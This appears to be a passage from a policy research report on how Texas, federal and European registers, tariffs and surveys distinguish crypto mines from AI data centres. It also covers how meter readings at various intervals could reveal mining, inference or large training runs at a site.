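Other ERCOT figures combine mines and data centers. Gravois (2025), in *ERCOT Large Load Loss/Reduction Events 2020-2024*, reports that ERCOT had approved 6,779 MW of large load to receive power, and that over 90 percent of it was "data center/crypto". Companies also use the terms loosely. The miner IREN, in its *PGRR Comments* (2026) on the Batch Zero rules, describes its 650 MW in Texas as "operating data centers", which could mean ASICs, GPUs or both.

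One ERCOT list makes almost exactly the distinctions an outsider would want, with separate entries for data centers used for artificial intelligence, cloud computing and storage, crypto mining, and financial processing (ERCOT, 2025). ERCOT applies these categories to *Load Resources*, customers that sell it the ability to reduce their power use when the grid needs it.

Since April 24, 2025, anyone registering a new Load Resource with ERCOT has had to choose its load type from a list. ERCOT's *Request to populate the type of Load associated with each Load Resource* (2025) asked companies representing Load Resources registered earlier to add this information by June 20. ERCOT wanted to know what kinds of customers were connecting to the grid and selling Load Resource services. The notice sets no date for reviewing the answers, which ERCOT treats as confidential, though it may release totals.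 ERCOT's *Types of Loads Associated with ERS Resources and Load Resources* (2025) extended the same list to its emergency response program, starting with the June to September term.

The list covers only customers that take part in these programs. AI operators are less willing than miners to cut their power use, so a converted site could leave its program instead of moving from the "crypto mining" entry to the "artificial intelligence" one.

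ERCOT began a broader classification later in 2025. Its *Initial collection of end-use industry classification for Load Points* (2025) required transmission companies, and operators of private networks with their own generation, to assign an industry by September 1 to connection points that met certain demand criteria. The label therefore usually comes from the company that owns the wires rather than the one that owns the computers. That company may know that a customer is a data center company without knowing what a tenant has installed.

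### Senate Bill 6 and the federal proceedings

Texas enacted Senate Bill 6 in June 2025. The law directs the Public Utility Commission of Texas, the state's electricity regulator, to set standards for new or expanded connections where a site's total demand exceeds 75 MW, according to Foley & Lardner's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections*. A mine that converts to AI computing within its existing capacity does not have a new or expanded connection in that sense.

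The Public Utility Commission of Texas (2025) summarized what customers would have to provide, including evidence that they control the site, a study fee, financial commitments, and details of backup generation that could carry at least half of the site's demand. In a grid emergency, ERCOT could order customers with such generation to run it or cut their load. Generators on that scale would hint at AI or cloud computing, but the list does not include the type of computing. ERCOT's own rules require a change of technology to be reported.

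The commission voted on March 12, 2026 to publish a draft of the main connection rule, according to Boldt's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update*. It has adopted a separate rule for large customers that share a connection with an existing generator. Texas RE's *Large Load Development* reports that the commission approved Batch Zero on June 18.

On the same day, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity transmission, issued orders to six regional grid operators: PJM, SPP, NYISO, MISO, CAISO and ISO-NE (Climate Solutions Law, 2026). ERCOT did not receive one because its grid is largely outside FERC's jurisdiction. Each operator had 60 days to defend its rules for connecting large customers or propose new ones. Husch Blackwell identifies faster and more efficient studies as one of five areas for reform.

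The orders do not themselves change any operator's rules, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*. They do not create a national form for sites to declare their use or require sites to keep such a declaration current, though an individual operator could propose either. FERC has also left its wider rulemaking docket open, as McGuireWoods notes, so it could still act nationally.

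The reliability organization NERC may collect more information about these sites, because it plans to register some of their owners directly. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q1 2026 Update* (2026) proposes using "specific physical and electrical criteria" to decide who must register, and anticipates a first mandatory standard by the end of 2026. NERC calls both mines and AI data centers "computational loads", so if a site is still above the thresholds after conversion, its owner could remain registered in the same category.

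NERC has pressed harder for accurate electrical models. On May 4, 2026, it issued its highest level of alert, for the third time in its history, after computing sites had unexpectedly disconnected from the grid. LexBlog reports that the alert calls for modeling requirements and new system studies. NERC had earlier recommended continually updating models as sites expand or change design, according to Certrec's *NERC Level 2 Industry Recommendation*. If utilities follow this advice, a conversion will be more likely to add a new model, with its date, to their files.

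### Generators behind the meter

A site with its own generators can run more computers than its grid connection alone would support. In a *private use network*, a customer and a generator share a grid connection. ERCOT counts only the net power that such a site takes from the grid in each 15-minute period, according to Moorty's *Co-located Load Generation in ERCOT*. If the computers and cooling use 200 MW and a gas generator on the site produces 150 MW, ERCOT records 50 MW of load.

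The engineers are likely to know the larger figure. In ERCOT's survey, the customer reports how much of its load it will supply itself, and when an owner applies to connect a large generator and a large load together, the study must cover the full requested load. But this information stays in the confidential file, so an outsider working from ERCOT's load totals would see a site a quarter of its real size.

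On-site generation can also hide growth during a conversion. The owner of a 100 MW mine could add 100 MW of generation, install AI equipment that uses 200 MW, and still draw no more than 100 MW from the grid. State regulators might learn of the generators through air permits or, if the power plant already existed, through the Texas rule on shared connections. A site that never connects to the grid has no connection file.

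## Registers, tariffs and statistics that name mining or data centers

Grid companies mainly need to know how a site behaves electrically, but some other bodies need to know what kind of computing it does, usually because a fee, tax or legal duty depends on it. Texas keeps a register of large mines, several utilities charge miners a separate rate, and governments in the United States and Europe collect statistics on data centers.

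Records like these could plausibly separate mines from AI sites. Bitcoin mining is easy to define, and the ASICs used for it can do nothing else. The operator knows which machines it has, a regulator can fine it for a false answer, and an inspector could settle most disputes by walking through the building. Because a conversion takes months, an entry that the operator updates once a year should rarely be wrong for long. Texas has come close to setting up such a register.

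### The Texas mining register

Texas Senate Bill 1929, enacted in 2023, requires large cryptocurrency mines on the ERCOT grid to register with the state. The Texas Utilities Code, under *Large Flexible Load Registration*, defines a mine as a facility that "uses electronic equipment to add virtual currency transactions to a distributed ledger". The definition depends on what the machines do, so it would cover GPUs mining a smaller currency as well as ASICs mining bitcoin.

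The Public Utility Commission of Texas set the registration rules in November 2024 in its *Order Adopting New 16 TAC §25.114*. An operator must register a mine if its total load is more than 75 MW and at least 10 percent of its peak demand is *interruptible*, meaning the operator can choose to cut it in response to electricity prices, grid conditions or the summer demand peaks that ERCOT uses to divide transmission costs. New mines must register within one working day after their electricity service begins, while existing mines had until February 1, 2025.

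The operator gives its name and parent company, the site's address and meter identifier, and the owner of the property or the company hosting the machines. It describes the buildings, including whether they are fixed or movable, and states what percentage of the load is interruptible. It reports the previous year's peak demand and total electricity use, and forecasts peak demand for the next five years.

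A company representative must swear that all of this is "true, correct, and complete". The mining company MARA asked for the weaker wording "accurate to the best of their knowledge", but the commission refused. The Texas utility TCEC accepts roughly that weaker wording on its connection form. KERA News reports that failing to register can bring a fine of up to $25,000 per violation per day. The fine is the only sanction, and an unregistered mine can legally keep running.

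The register is less useful for a site that mines and does other computing. Satoshi Energy, which commented on the draft, suggested recording the share of each site's load used for mining and exempting sites where that share was below half. The commission declined both suggestions because the statute applies to any mining facility that meets the size and interruptibility tests.

A site with a peak demand of 300 MW might have 270 MW of AI computing that the operator never interrupts and 30 MW of mining that it can switch off. Exactly 10 percent of the load would be interruptible, so the operator would have to register the site as a mine and report all 300 MW. If the operator replaced 1 MW of mining machines with AI servers, the site would fall below 10 percent and no longer have to be registered, although 29 MW of mining would remain.

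The commission also declined to create a process for removing converted sites. It said an operator who repurposes a mine may let the registration lapse. Registrations expire on March 1 each year unless the operator renews them, and operators must report changes to the required information within 30 days. But the required information doesn't include the type of computing. An operator who replaced ASICs with accelerators might have to report a lower percentage of interruptible load, but wouldn't have to explain why.

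If an operator renews its registration on March 1, 2027, and converts the whole site that April, the entry could stay on the register until March 1, 2028. Commission staff then have until the end of 2028 to identify registrations that operators didn't renew, and until January 31, 2029, to send ERCOT the list. ERCOT might not hear from the commission until 21 months after the conversion, though staff can contact operators earlier and ERCOT may learn of the change from the utility.

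Even then, an operator that doesn't renew may have converted the site, closed it, reduced its load below the threshold or forgotten to file. Core Scientific plans to stop mining by the end of 2026. If its Pecos site is on the register, the company could let the entry lapse in March 2027 whether or not any AI computing has started there.

The draft rule would have required details of any on-site backup generation. New generators are one of the clearer signs that a mine is becoming an AI data center, but the commission dropped the requirement because it wanted to keep closer to the statute and reduce the burden on registrants. It also refused a request from the Sierra Club, an environmental group, to encourage mines below 75 MW to register, so the registry leaves out small sites such as MARA's 10 MW container installations.

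Outsiders cannot check any of this, because the commission collects the registrations through a system the public can't see. The commission and ERCOT probably have the best list of large Texas mines, but they would have to combine it with other records to follow a site after it stops mining.

### Rates for miners and data centers

A utility that charges miners a separate rate has more reason to keep its records current, because the classification determines the bill. It also has meters at the site and staff who can visit.

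The public utility districts of Grant and Chelan counties in Washington State sell cheap hydroelectric power, which attracted many miners in 2017 and 2018. Grant County responded by creating a rate class, "evolving industries", for businesses whose demand it considered unusually risky. The utility judged that risk by looking at uncertain regulation, the industry's financial prospects and the share of the county's electricity the industry might use. It put cryptocurrency mining in this class but not the large cloud data centers that Microsoft and others run in the county. Miners challenged the rate in federal court and lost.

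Chelan County also set a separate rate for cryptocurrency mining. It already had one for "high density loads", computing sites that use at least 250 kilowatt-hours per square foot a year. Density alone would be a poor way to separate mining from AI. Core Scientific's planned 185 MW, 431,000-square-foot building at Pecos would use about 3,760 kilowatt-hours per square foot a year at full power, 15 times Chelan's threshold. Mines and ordinary server halls can also easily exceed the threshold, so the utility still needs to know what the computers are used for.

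Hydro-Québec, Quebec's publicly owned utility, defines its mining class by how the power is used. Its Rate CB covers "cryptographic use applied to blockchains" at sites with at least 50 kilowatts of available power, a far lower threshold than in Texas. Customers on the rate must cut their demand when the utility asks, for up to a few hundred hours a year.

In these places a miner usually pays more than another large customer or accepts worse terms, so an owner who converts to AI computing has good reason to tell the utility quickly and ask for a different rate. An owner who is still mining has a reason to deny it. The records are therefore more likely to miss an active mining site than to list a converted site as still mining. Chelan County found unauthorized mining in homes and commercial buildings in 2018 and responded with tougher penalties.

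In 2024 AEP Ohio, which serves the area around Columbus, proposed special terms for data centers of 25 MW or more, and for "mobile data centers", including cryptocurrency mines, of 1 MW or more. The state's utility commission approved terms for large new data centers in July 2025. These customers must pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. The purpose is to stop other customers from paying for power lines that a data center asked for and then didn't need.

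AEP Ohio has little reason to classify AI clusters separately from conventional cloud data centers, or training separately from inference, because customers that reserve the same capacity leave it with much the same financial risk. A regulator would want evidence that one kind of use costs more to serve before approving different rates.

### Sweden's audits

Besides tariffs, state policies can give operators a reason to call a site a mine or to avoid that label. The Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* notes that some American states have considered or imposed limits on mining, while others have offered miners tax incentives and cheaper electricity.

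Swedish tax rules give bitcoin miners a financial reason to misdescribe themselves as sellers of computing services. A company that sells such services charges its customers value-added tax (VAT) and can reclaim the VAT it pays on equipment and electricity. A company that mines bitcoin for itself has no customer in the same sense, and the Swedish Tax Agency holds that it cannot reclaim the tax. For a mine with thousands of imported machines, the sum involved is very large.

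The agency audited 21 companies that had mined cryptocurrency in data centers between 2020 and 2023. It concluded that 18 of them had described their business misleadingly or incompletely, for example by presenting mining as the sale of computing power to customers. The agency demanded close to 1 billion kronor (about $90 million) in total. Some companies appealed, and a few had their assessments changed.

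The agency presumably chose companies it already suspected, so 18 out of 21 is not an error rate for Swedish data centers in general. But the result shows that a self-reported category can be wrong for years at many large sites when nobody checks it. The errors all made mining look like other computing, so a researcher who relied on the companies' descriptions would have counted too many conventional or AI data centers and too few mines.

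The audits also support the case for such categories, because the agency could establish what the companies were doing. A tax auditor can ask for sales contracts and trace payments, and a company that claims to rent out computing power should have paying customers. Mining leaves records of ASIC purchases and bitcoin income. The weakness in Sweden was that the audits came long after the false descriptions.

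The Texas register has no comparable check. An operator who lies in the affidavit can be penalized, but the rule doesn't provide for routine inspections, and staff checking renewals would have no reason to notice a mine that never registered.

### Counting American mines

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) covers the whole country but has much less information about individual sites. Grist's *Data centers' electricity use is soaring* explains that surveys of utilities' sales generally divide customers into residential, commercial, industrial and transportation. A utility could report a mine as commercial or industrial and leave it in the same group after it became an AI data center.

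EIA's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (February 2024) identified 137 mining sites from trade publications, company reports, news articles, internet searches and miners' replies to members of Congress. The agency found maximum power figures for 101 of them, totaling 10,275 MW. That total is often quoted beside the count of 137, but it leaves out 36 of the sites. Only 52 sites had good enough information on both location and capacity for the agency to map them.

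The 10,275 MW is also a maximum. The agency assumed that miners used 80 percent of their capacity, based on what a few of them had reported to it. That gives about 70 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) a year.

The EIA checked its count of sites against a second estimate, which started from mining's worldwide electricity use. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research group, estimates that use from the bitcoin network's total computing speed and the efficiency of the machines that would be profitable to run. Its range for 2023 was 67 to 240 TWh. About 38 percent of mining was in the United States in January 2022, the latest month available, so the EIA estimated American use at 25 to 91 TWh. The figure from the count of sites falls inside that range, but the range is so wide that this is only weak confirmation.

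The list was accurate, at best, for early 2024, just before the wave of conversions, so anyone using it now would have to check each site again. The agency had warned that mines were hard to find among millions of electricity customers, that miners moved their machines in search of cheaper power, and that ownership changed.

It had planned to replace the list with a mandatory survey, Form EIA-862. The White House budget office, which must approve federal surveys, gave the agency emergency clearance on January 26, 2024, to collect monthly data from February through July. On February 9 the agency published *Agency Information Collection Proposed Extension* (2024), which invited comments on whether the survey was necessary and how much work it would involve.

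The survey lasted only a few weeks. According to Reuters' *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use*, it stopped after two mining companies sued, arguing that it was rushed and invasive. Blockchaining's *The Federal Government Still Does Not Know How Much Electricity Crypto Mining*, an anonymous web page, dates the withdrawal to March 1 and reports that the EIA agreed in a settlement to destroy the data it had received. The EIA's own page confirms only that it discontinued the collection.

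The United States therefore has no official series that would show mining capacity falling as AI capacity rises. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centers used about 176 TWh in 2023, and the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* notes that this figure excludes cryptocurrency mining. When a mine converts, its electricity use moves into the data center total. If every mine in the EIA's estimate converted without changing its electricity use, the data center total would rise by about 70 TWh, or 40 percent, without any increase in the country's electricity use.

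The laboratory also projects that data centers' share of American electricity use will grow from 4.4 percent to between 6.7 and 12 percent by 2028, according to ARI's *Information is Power* (2026). Some of that growth could come from former mines, but national statistics don't show how much because no federal survey tracks individual sites as they change from mines to data centers.

### The new data center surveys

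The EIA currently plans to survey data centers. In March 2026 it started three voluntary pilots, using web surveys in Texas and Washington State and interviews in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. It identified 196 companies and asked each for information on at least one data center. The topics include electricity consumption, energy sources, cooling and "server metrics".

The EIA's description of a data center may not cover mines. In a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, EIA administrator Tristan Abbey described data centers as buildings, or parts of buildings, that mainly house "computer servers and associated IT equipment". An AI hall clearly qualifies, but a mining company could argue that ASICs in shipping containers are neither servers nor in a building. Reuters, however, calls mines a different type of data center.

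On November 27, 2026, the agency proposed a national survey, Form EIA-872, for all data centers designed for at least 1 MW of IT power. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the agency expects about 1,400 respondents, each spending almost nine hours a year on the form. The agency would run the survey in 2027, ask about the previous year, and publish only totals. Comments are open until January 26, 2027.

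A conversion would be slow to appear because the agency collects data annually. If an operator opened an AI hall in January 2027, the agency would not ask about that year until 2028. A site's first return could help the agency's statisticians spot a conversion, especially if they compared its address with their old list of mines, but outsiders would see only a slightly larger national total.

Voltgrid News also reports that the notice lists no questions and doesn't specify whether companies would have to answer. Abbey's letter had described the pilots as a step toward a mandatory survey. Warren and Senator Josh Hawley had pressed for one, arguing in a letter published by Senator Warren's office that a 1974 law already lets the agency demand data from major energy users.

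According to devtake's *The US government is about to make data centers show their power*, the senators also wanted companies to report the energy used by "AI-configured servers" separately from other work. Unlike the mining categories, such a question would separate AI from conventional cloud computing. Its value would depend on whether the definition of these servers excluded other GPU work, and it would still count training and inference together.

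Congress may require utilities to report a separate set of figures. Vincent (2026), in *5 Things You Didn't Know About BAAJA and Data Centers*, writes that the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act had passed the Senate by November 25. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, in *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), reports that Congress passed it on December 1, though other coverage has not yet confirmed this. The outlet adds that the bill would have the EIA include computing sites in Form 861, its annual survey of utilities. If "computing" includes mines on that form, a converted site might stay under the same heading.

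Texas has asked far more questions than the EIA is likely to. On the governor's orders, ERCOT surveyed the developers of more than 400 data center projects, asking over 250 questions about their electricity, water, tax breaks and effects on neighbors. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that 95 percent of the projects responded. ERCOT will publish an individual project's answers only if the developer consents, and by December 3 only six projects had indicated that they would.

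ERCOT thought some developers were worried about revealing exact locations, so it offered to publish the county instead. The survey may give state officials a detailed picture of these projects at the end of 2026, but ERCOT has conducted it as a single audit and would have to repeat it to learn which projects later changed their plans.

### Norway and the European Union

European governments have gone further in making reporting compulsory, with much lower thresholds. Since 2025, Norway has required operators of data centers with more than 0.5 MW of subscribed power to register with the national communications authority. Operators must identify the people responsible for the site and describe its services. The government introduced the requirement partly to learn more about cryptocurrency mining, which it wanted to discourage.

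A low registration threshold helps in finding computing sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how countries could enforce agreements on AI, reports that satellites can reliably detect data centers above about 10 MW but might miss smaller ones. A register that starts at 0.5 MW should include many sites that satellites might miss, provided that their operators register.

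The Norwegian description of services could distinguish a mine from an AI cloud if the operator wrote it accurately and updated it after a conversion. But an AI company and a conventional cloud company could both truthfully call their service cloud computing, so the authority would need more specific categories to separate them consistently.

The European Union's scheme is mainly about energy efficiency. Under a 2024 regulation, operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power report every year to a European database, either directly or through a national system. They report each site's floor area, electricity and water use, waste heat, renewable energy use, server and storage capacity, and data traffic. They also state whether the site serves its owner or outside customers, as in colocation. The EU publishes totals rather than figures for individual sites.

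None of these items names mining or AI. A mine would still stand out if its operator reported honestly, because mining needs very little storage or outside data traffic relative to the electricity it uses. Storage and traffic figures would be less useful for telling AI from conventional cloud computing, since both kinds of site can have large storage systems and heavy outside traffic. A training cluster's heaviest traffic runs between its own accelerators, so a measure of data entering and leaving the building would miss it.

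In the EU, a colocation owner also has difficulty reporting on machines that belong to its tenants. It can measure the power going to each hall, but it may have to ask the tenants about the servers' capacity. If they don't answer, its report could contain excellent energy figures but almost no information about computing.

### What the categories separate

The table compares the main records by who classifies a site, the smallest site they cover and how a mine that became an AI data center would be treated.

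| Record | Who supplies the category | Smallest site | After a mine converts to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas mining register | Mine operator | More than 75 MW, at least 10% interruptible | Operator can let the entry lapse |
| EIA list of mines (2024) | EIA, from public sources | None set | Site stays on the list, which the agency compiled once |
| Proposed Form EIA-872 | Data center operator | 1 MW of IT power | Site should enter the survey, if it wasn't already included |
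| Hydro-Québec's Rate CB | Utility, from the customer's use | 50 kilowatts | Customer should move to another rate |
| Norwegian register | Data center operator | More than 0.5 MW | Site stays registered, and its description should change |
| EU reporting scheme | Data center operator | 0.5 MW of IT power | Site keeps reporting the same items |

The Texas register and the electricity rates for mining can separate mining from other computing if someone corrects the entry after a conversion and checks the claims of operators who have a reason to lie. A site that leaves a mining rate but keeps drawing 100 MW has probably moved to another kind of computing, and an analyst could then look for building permits or a lease that identifies the tenant.

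None of the six records in the table has a published category that separates AI from conventional cloud computing. ERCOT's confidential list of load types separates the two, but only for customers that sell reductions in demand to ERCOT. If the EIA adopted the senators' proposed question about AI servers, it would apply more widely.

No register, rate or survey described here separates training from inference. An annual category would capture that distinction poorly, because one cluster can do both in the same year. Either label would then be wrong for part of the year, even if the operator reported honestly and the regulator checked the site on the day of the filing.

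## What meter readings can show about the work being done

An operator may update a register entry once a year, but a meter records a site's power draw continuously. Its readings could expose an unreported change, such as a mine that has stopped mining or a cluster that has switched from inference to training. How much the readings show depends mostly on the interval between them. A utility may keep monthly totals, ERCOT works in 15-minute periods, and researchers have clamped probes to single AI chips and taken millions of readings a second.

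### Monthly totals

A Bitcoin mine, an AI cluster and a cloud data center can all use the same amount of electricity in a month, and the monthly total alone would not distinguish them. A 100 MW mine running at full power uses 72,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) in a 30-day month. If the operator cuts the load to 15 MW for two hours on ten of those days, the total falls to 70,300 MWh, about 2 percent less. An AI cluster with a steady draw of 97.6 MW would use the same amount, as would a cloud data center whose load varied around that average.

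Monthly totals are more useful for noticing that a conversion may have begun. At Hyperscale Data's Michigan site, they would show the drop when mining stopped, the gap that followed and the first rise once AI computing starts. The drop alone could also mean that the miner had run out of money. If an owner replaced air-cooled mining machines with air-cooled GPUs one hall at a time, there might be no gap, and the monthly totals might barely change.

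### Hourly and 15-minute readings

Hourly readings show how power use changes over the day, a pattern that differs somewhat between kinds of work. The table gives the usual description of each and the evidence for it.

| Work | Usual shape over a day | Common reason for a sharp drop | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining | Flat, close to capacity | High electricity prices or an expected summer peak | Measured load in Texas, 2021–2022 |
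| Conventional cloud | Smooth rise and fall with users' activity | Switch to backup power | Engineers' descriptions |
| AI inference | Daily and weekly cycle, with spikes | Switch to backup power | Simulations and descriptions |
| AI training | Flat and high for days or months | Pause to save a checkpoint, or the end of a job | Simulations and descriptions |

Only the mining row is based on measurements of whole sites. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) note in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* that facility-scale measurements of AI computing are proprietary, so researchers mostly have to simulate them.

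*Unlocking AI Data Center Interconnection Capacity* (2026) compares simulated power profiles by *load factor*, the average draw over a day divided by the peak. The profiles come from a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory load-shape tool. The load factor is 98.68 percent for training, 92.28 percent for inference, and 95.38 percent for a mixture of the two. Each figure describes one simulated day, so the decimals suggest more precision than the method can give.

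A mine could match either end of that range. At a steady 100 MW, it would have a load factor of 100 percent, much like training. If the operator cut the load to 15 MW for two hours, the day's load factor would be 92.9 percent, close to the inference figure. An analyst would need hourly readings, not just the load factor, to see that the mine's load dropped sharply for two hours while the inference site's changed gradually.

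It isn't clear how much inference sites vary in practice. Huang and colleagues describe relatively low average power, short spikes, and daily peaks during business and social hours, which seems inconsistent with a load factor of 92 percent. Both could be right for different operators. One that serves a single popular product may have idle machines at night, while another may run training jobs during those hours and keep its power use steadier.

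Training draws power more steadily, and at hourly intervals it looks like "a large, relatively firm industrial load", according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*. But a training site's power use may still follow a daily cycle if its chillers work harder in the afternoon heat, and an analyst could mistake that cycle for users' activity.

A site whose power draw levels off at three quarters of its design rating may be full. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) scaled up measurements of real AI servers to a simulated data center, which reached only 73 to 80 percent of its design rating with every server in use. The simulation left out cooling and electrical losses, which the paper puts at perhaps less than 10 percent of the total at the most modern large sites.

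For identifying conventional cloud computing, the amount of power a site draws may be a better clue than how that draw varies over time. *Corrected Surrebuttal Testimony of Claire M. Eubanks, P.E* (Eubanks, 2025), filed by an engineer on the staff of Missouri's utility regulator, includes a NERC white paper on large loads as an attachment. The white paper says that traditional data centers' power use varies little and that many draw less than 30 MW. A former mine that now draws 300 MW around the clock is therefore more likely to hold AI accelerators than ordinary servers, though a large cloud campus could also reach that size by adding buildings.

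Readings taken every 15 minutes show when a drop in power starts and ends more precisely than hourly readings, but they do little to distinguish the kinds of work. When the software that schedules jobs leaves many accelerators idle, a site's power can drop from nearly full to 20 or 25 percent within seconds and recover just as fast, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*. If a 100 MW training site falls to 25 MW for 30 seconds, the average for that 15-minute period drops by only 2.5 MW, which a change in the cooling load could easily hide.

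### Cuts in power as evidence of mining

The most familiar sign of a mine on a load curve is a large drop in power use when electricity is expensive. *High Resolution Modeling and Analysis of Cryptocurrency Mining's Impact on Power Grids* (2022) plots real mining load in Ward County, Texas, from July 7 to 13, 2022, and shows repeated cuts.

*Hashprice moderates the electricity demand response of Bitcoin miners* (Majumder, 2026) examined the pattern more systematically, using confidential hourly ERCOT data on large flexible loads in three areas of Texas from parts of 2021 and 2022. Most of these customers were probably miners, though the category may include others.

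A miner gains from running a machine only while the machine's income exceeds its electricity cost. That income depends on the *hashprice*, the expected daily revenue from a given computing speed. Majumder uses a reference hashprice of $0.15 a day for each trillion hashes per second. At that hashprice, a machine that draws 30 watts per trillion hashes per second uses 0.72 kilowatt-hours to earn $0.15, so it breaks even when electricity costs about $208 per MWh. A less efficient machine that draws 60 watts for the same speed breaks even at about $104. As electricity prices rise, miners are likely to switch off their least efficient machines first.

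The Texas data fit this account. Mining load stayed near its maximum while electricity was cheap and began to fall once the price passed a threshold, which was higher when the hashprice was higher. Beyond that threshold, a 10 percent rise in the electricity price reduced the load by about 5 percent when the hashprice was at its 25th percentile, about 3 percent at the median, and close to zero at the 75th percentile.

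Texas miners also cut their load to avoid transmission charges. A large customer's charge for the following year can depend on how much power it uses during the grid's peak in each month from June to September. The peak interval isn't certain until the month is over, so a customer that wants to be sure of avoiding it has to cut its load on many afternoons. Majumder estimates that between noon and 7 p.m. in those months, mining load was about 9 percent lower than otherwise in 2021 and about 39 percent lower in 2022. The load also fell further as demand approached the monthly peak. He found no such pattern on summer nights or in other seasons, which makes it more likely that the charges caused the cuts.

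In Texas, repeated cuts in power use on hot afternoons are fairly good evidence that a site is mining. A lack of cuts is much weaker evidence that it is doing something else, because miners hardly respond to electricity prices when mining pays well. The estimates of this response are also for whole areas, and individual mines may have contracts that give them more or less reason to cut.

AI sites may increasingly have to cut their load too. In Texas, some may have to under Senate Bill 6 or their Batch Zero commitments. In the Missouri case, Eubanks recommended tariff wording that would let the utility Evergy interrupt large customers in grid emergencies under the same circumstances as other customers. A witness for the state's Office of the Public Counsel wanted mandatory emergency cuts. These terms apply to large customers in general, so a cut during an emergency is weak evidence of what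 a customer's computers do.

An AI operator can also draw less power from the grid by starting its backup generators. The grid meter then shows a dip, even though the servers are running as before. Large AI sites in Texas could save on transmission charges this way if their permits allow them to run the generators often enough.

How far a site's power draw falls during a cut may help distinguish mining from AI computing. A miner can switch its machines off completely, and Majumder's data included hours with zero recorded load. Idle accelerators still use power. If the 20 to 25 percent floor holds, a 100 MW AI site that paused its jobs would still draw 20 to 25 MW unless the operator also shut down the servers or ran generators.

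A more specific test would compare a site's cuts in power use with the hashprice over several years. An AI operator has no reason to tolerate higher electricity prices when mining becomes more profitable, so a site that did so would very probably be a mine. Majumder found this relationship in nearly 30,000 hourly observations from three areas. A single site's record would be much noisier, and the operator might change the machines before an analyst had enough data.

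At a converted site, the price-driven cuts in power use should become shallower or stop. If Core Scientific's Denton site is becoming a firm load, its hourly readings should show fewer of these drops as AI computing takes over. Without the city's records, an analyst might have to wait for a period of low hashprice and expensive electricity to be sure the mining had stopped.

### The one-second training cycle

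Large training runs have a more distinctive power pattern at much shorter intervals. In *synchronous* training, thousands of accelerators each process a share of the data, then combine their results before any begins the next step. They use a lot of power while calculating and less while exchanging results. Because they all wait for the slowest machine, their power draw rises and falls together.

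Kimpson and colleagues use published estimates that this cycle lasts about one second and the calculating phase takes 55 to 80 percent of it. Power drops by roughly 30 percent during the exchange. In their model, inference has no shared rhythm because requests arrive and finish at different times. Mining machines do not wait for one another either, so their small fluctuations should largely cancel out across a site.

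Ordinary meters record average power, which hides the cycle. Suppose a cluster repeatedly draws 100 MW for 0.7 seconds and then 70 MW for 0.3 seconds. Its average draw is (0.7 × 100) + (0.3 × 70) = 91 MW, so a meter that averages over each full second always records 91 MW. A 15-minute reading covers about 900 of these cycles.

Averaging over τ seconds multiplies the size of a smooth swing in power of *f* cycles per second by |sin(π*f*τ) / (π*f*τ)|. At one cycle per second, averaging over half a second leaves 64 percent of the swing, averaging over one second leaves nothing, and averaging over 15 minutes leaves at most 0.04 percent. A meter must also normally take more than two readings per cycle, or it can miss the cycle or make it appear slower than it is.

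Some utilities are installing faster equipment for other reasons. Eubanks reports that Evergy now requires high-speed monitoring devices at large customers' sites to measure harmonics, which are distortions at multiples of the grid's normal frequency. A device that measures harmonics has to take readings far more often than twice a second, so it could in principle also record the training cycle. Finding the cycle later would depend on whether the utility kept the detailed readings or only summaries.

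### Detecting training at a site's meter

Kimpson and colleagues tested whether a meter on a whole data center could detect a training run. They simulated a site where one large job took 90 percent of the computing power. Four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs, which adapt existing models, shared the rest. They simulated 200 five-minute recordings in which the large job was training and 200 in which it was inference.

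Overheating chips or a congested network can slow every training step for seconds or hours, which changes the speed of the cycle. To allow for this, the researchers adapted a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a repeating signal as its frequency changes. When the operator made no attempt to hide the training, the method detected at least 96 percent of training runs while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the inference recordings. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98 percent of runs with a steady cycle but only 23 percent when the cycle's speed varied moderately.

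The main result assumes a meter that takes 20 readings a second without averaging. Detection remained nearly complete at two readings a second but fell to 33 percent at one. At 20 readings a second, detection was 94 percent when the meter averaged over half a second and 32 percent when it averaged over a full second. The researchers conclude that a meter should take at least two readings a second and average over no more than half a second. Meters that filter out fast changes before taking each reading would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the full range of training cycles.

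These are modest requirements for an electrical instrument, but the result is still a prediction because the researchers did not measure a real facility. They based the training part of the simulation on published measurements, but built the inference part themselves and have not checked it against real power data.

They also compared training only with inference, not with mining. A mine might be easier to separate from training, since nothing makes its machines' power use rise and fall together. However, the method detects any strong, regular cycle in the right range, and large batches of inference or a piece of equipment in the building could produce one. The researchers found that the power controls on one Nvidia A100 GPU produced their own oscillation, at roughly one cycle every two to three seconds. A verifier might have to learn a site's normal power cycles before trusting an alarm.

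With a 1 percent false-alarm rate, a site running only inference would trigger about three false alarms a day, because a day contains 288 five-minute recordings. The researchers reduced this by combining evidence from successive recordings, and had three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run. A correct alarm would still not give the size of the run, because converting energy into computation requires other information.

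Batteries can make the rapid power swings of training clusters harder to detect, even when an operator installs them only to help the grid. Engineers already regard these swings as a problem to control. A battery or other energy store can discharge while the accelerators are calculating and recharge while they exchange results, so the site draws steadier power. With enough storage, a meter at the grid connection would show an almost flat line.

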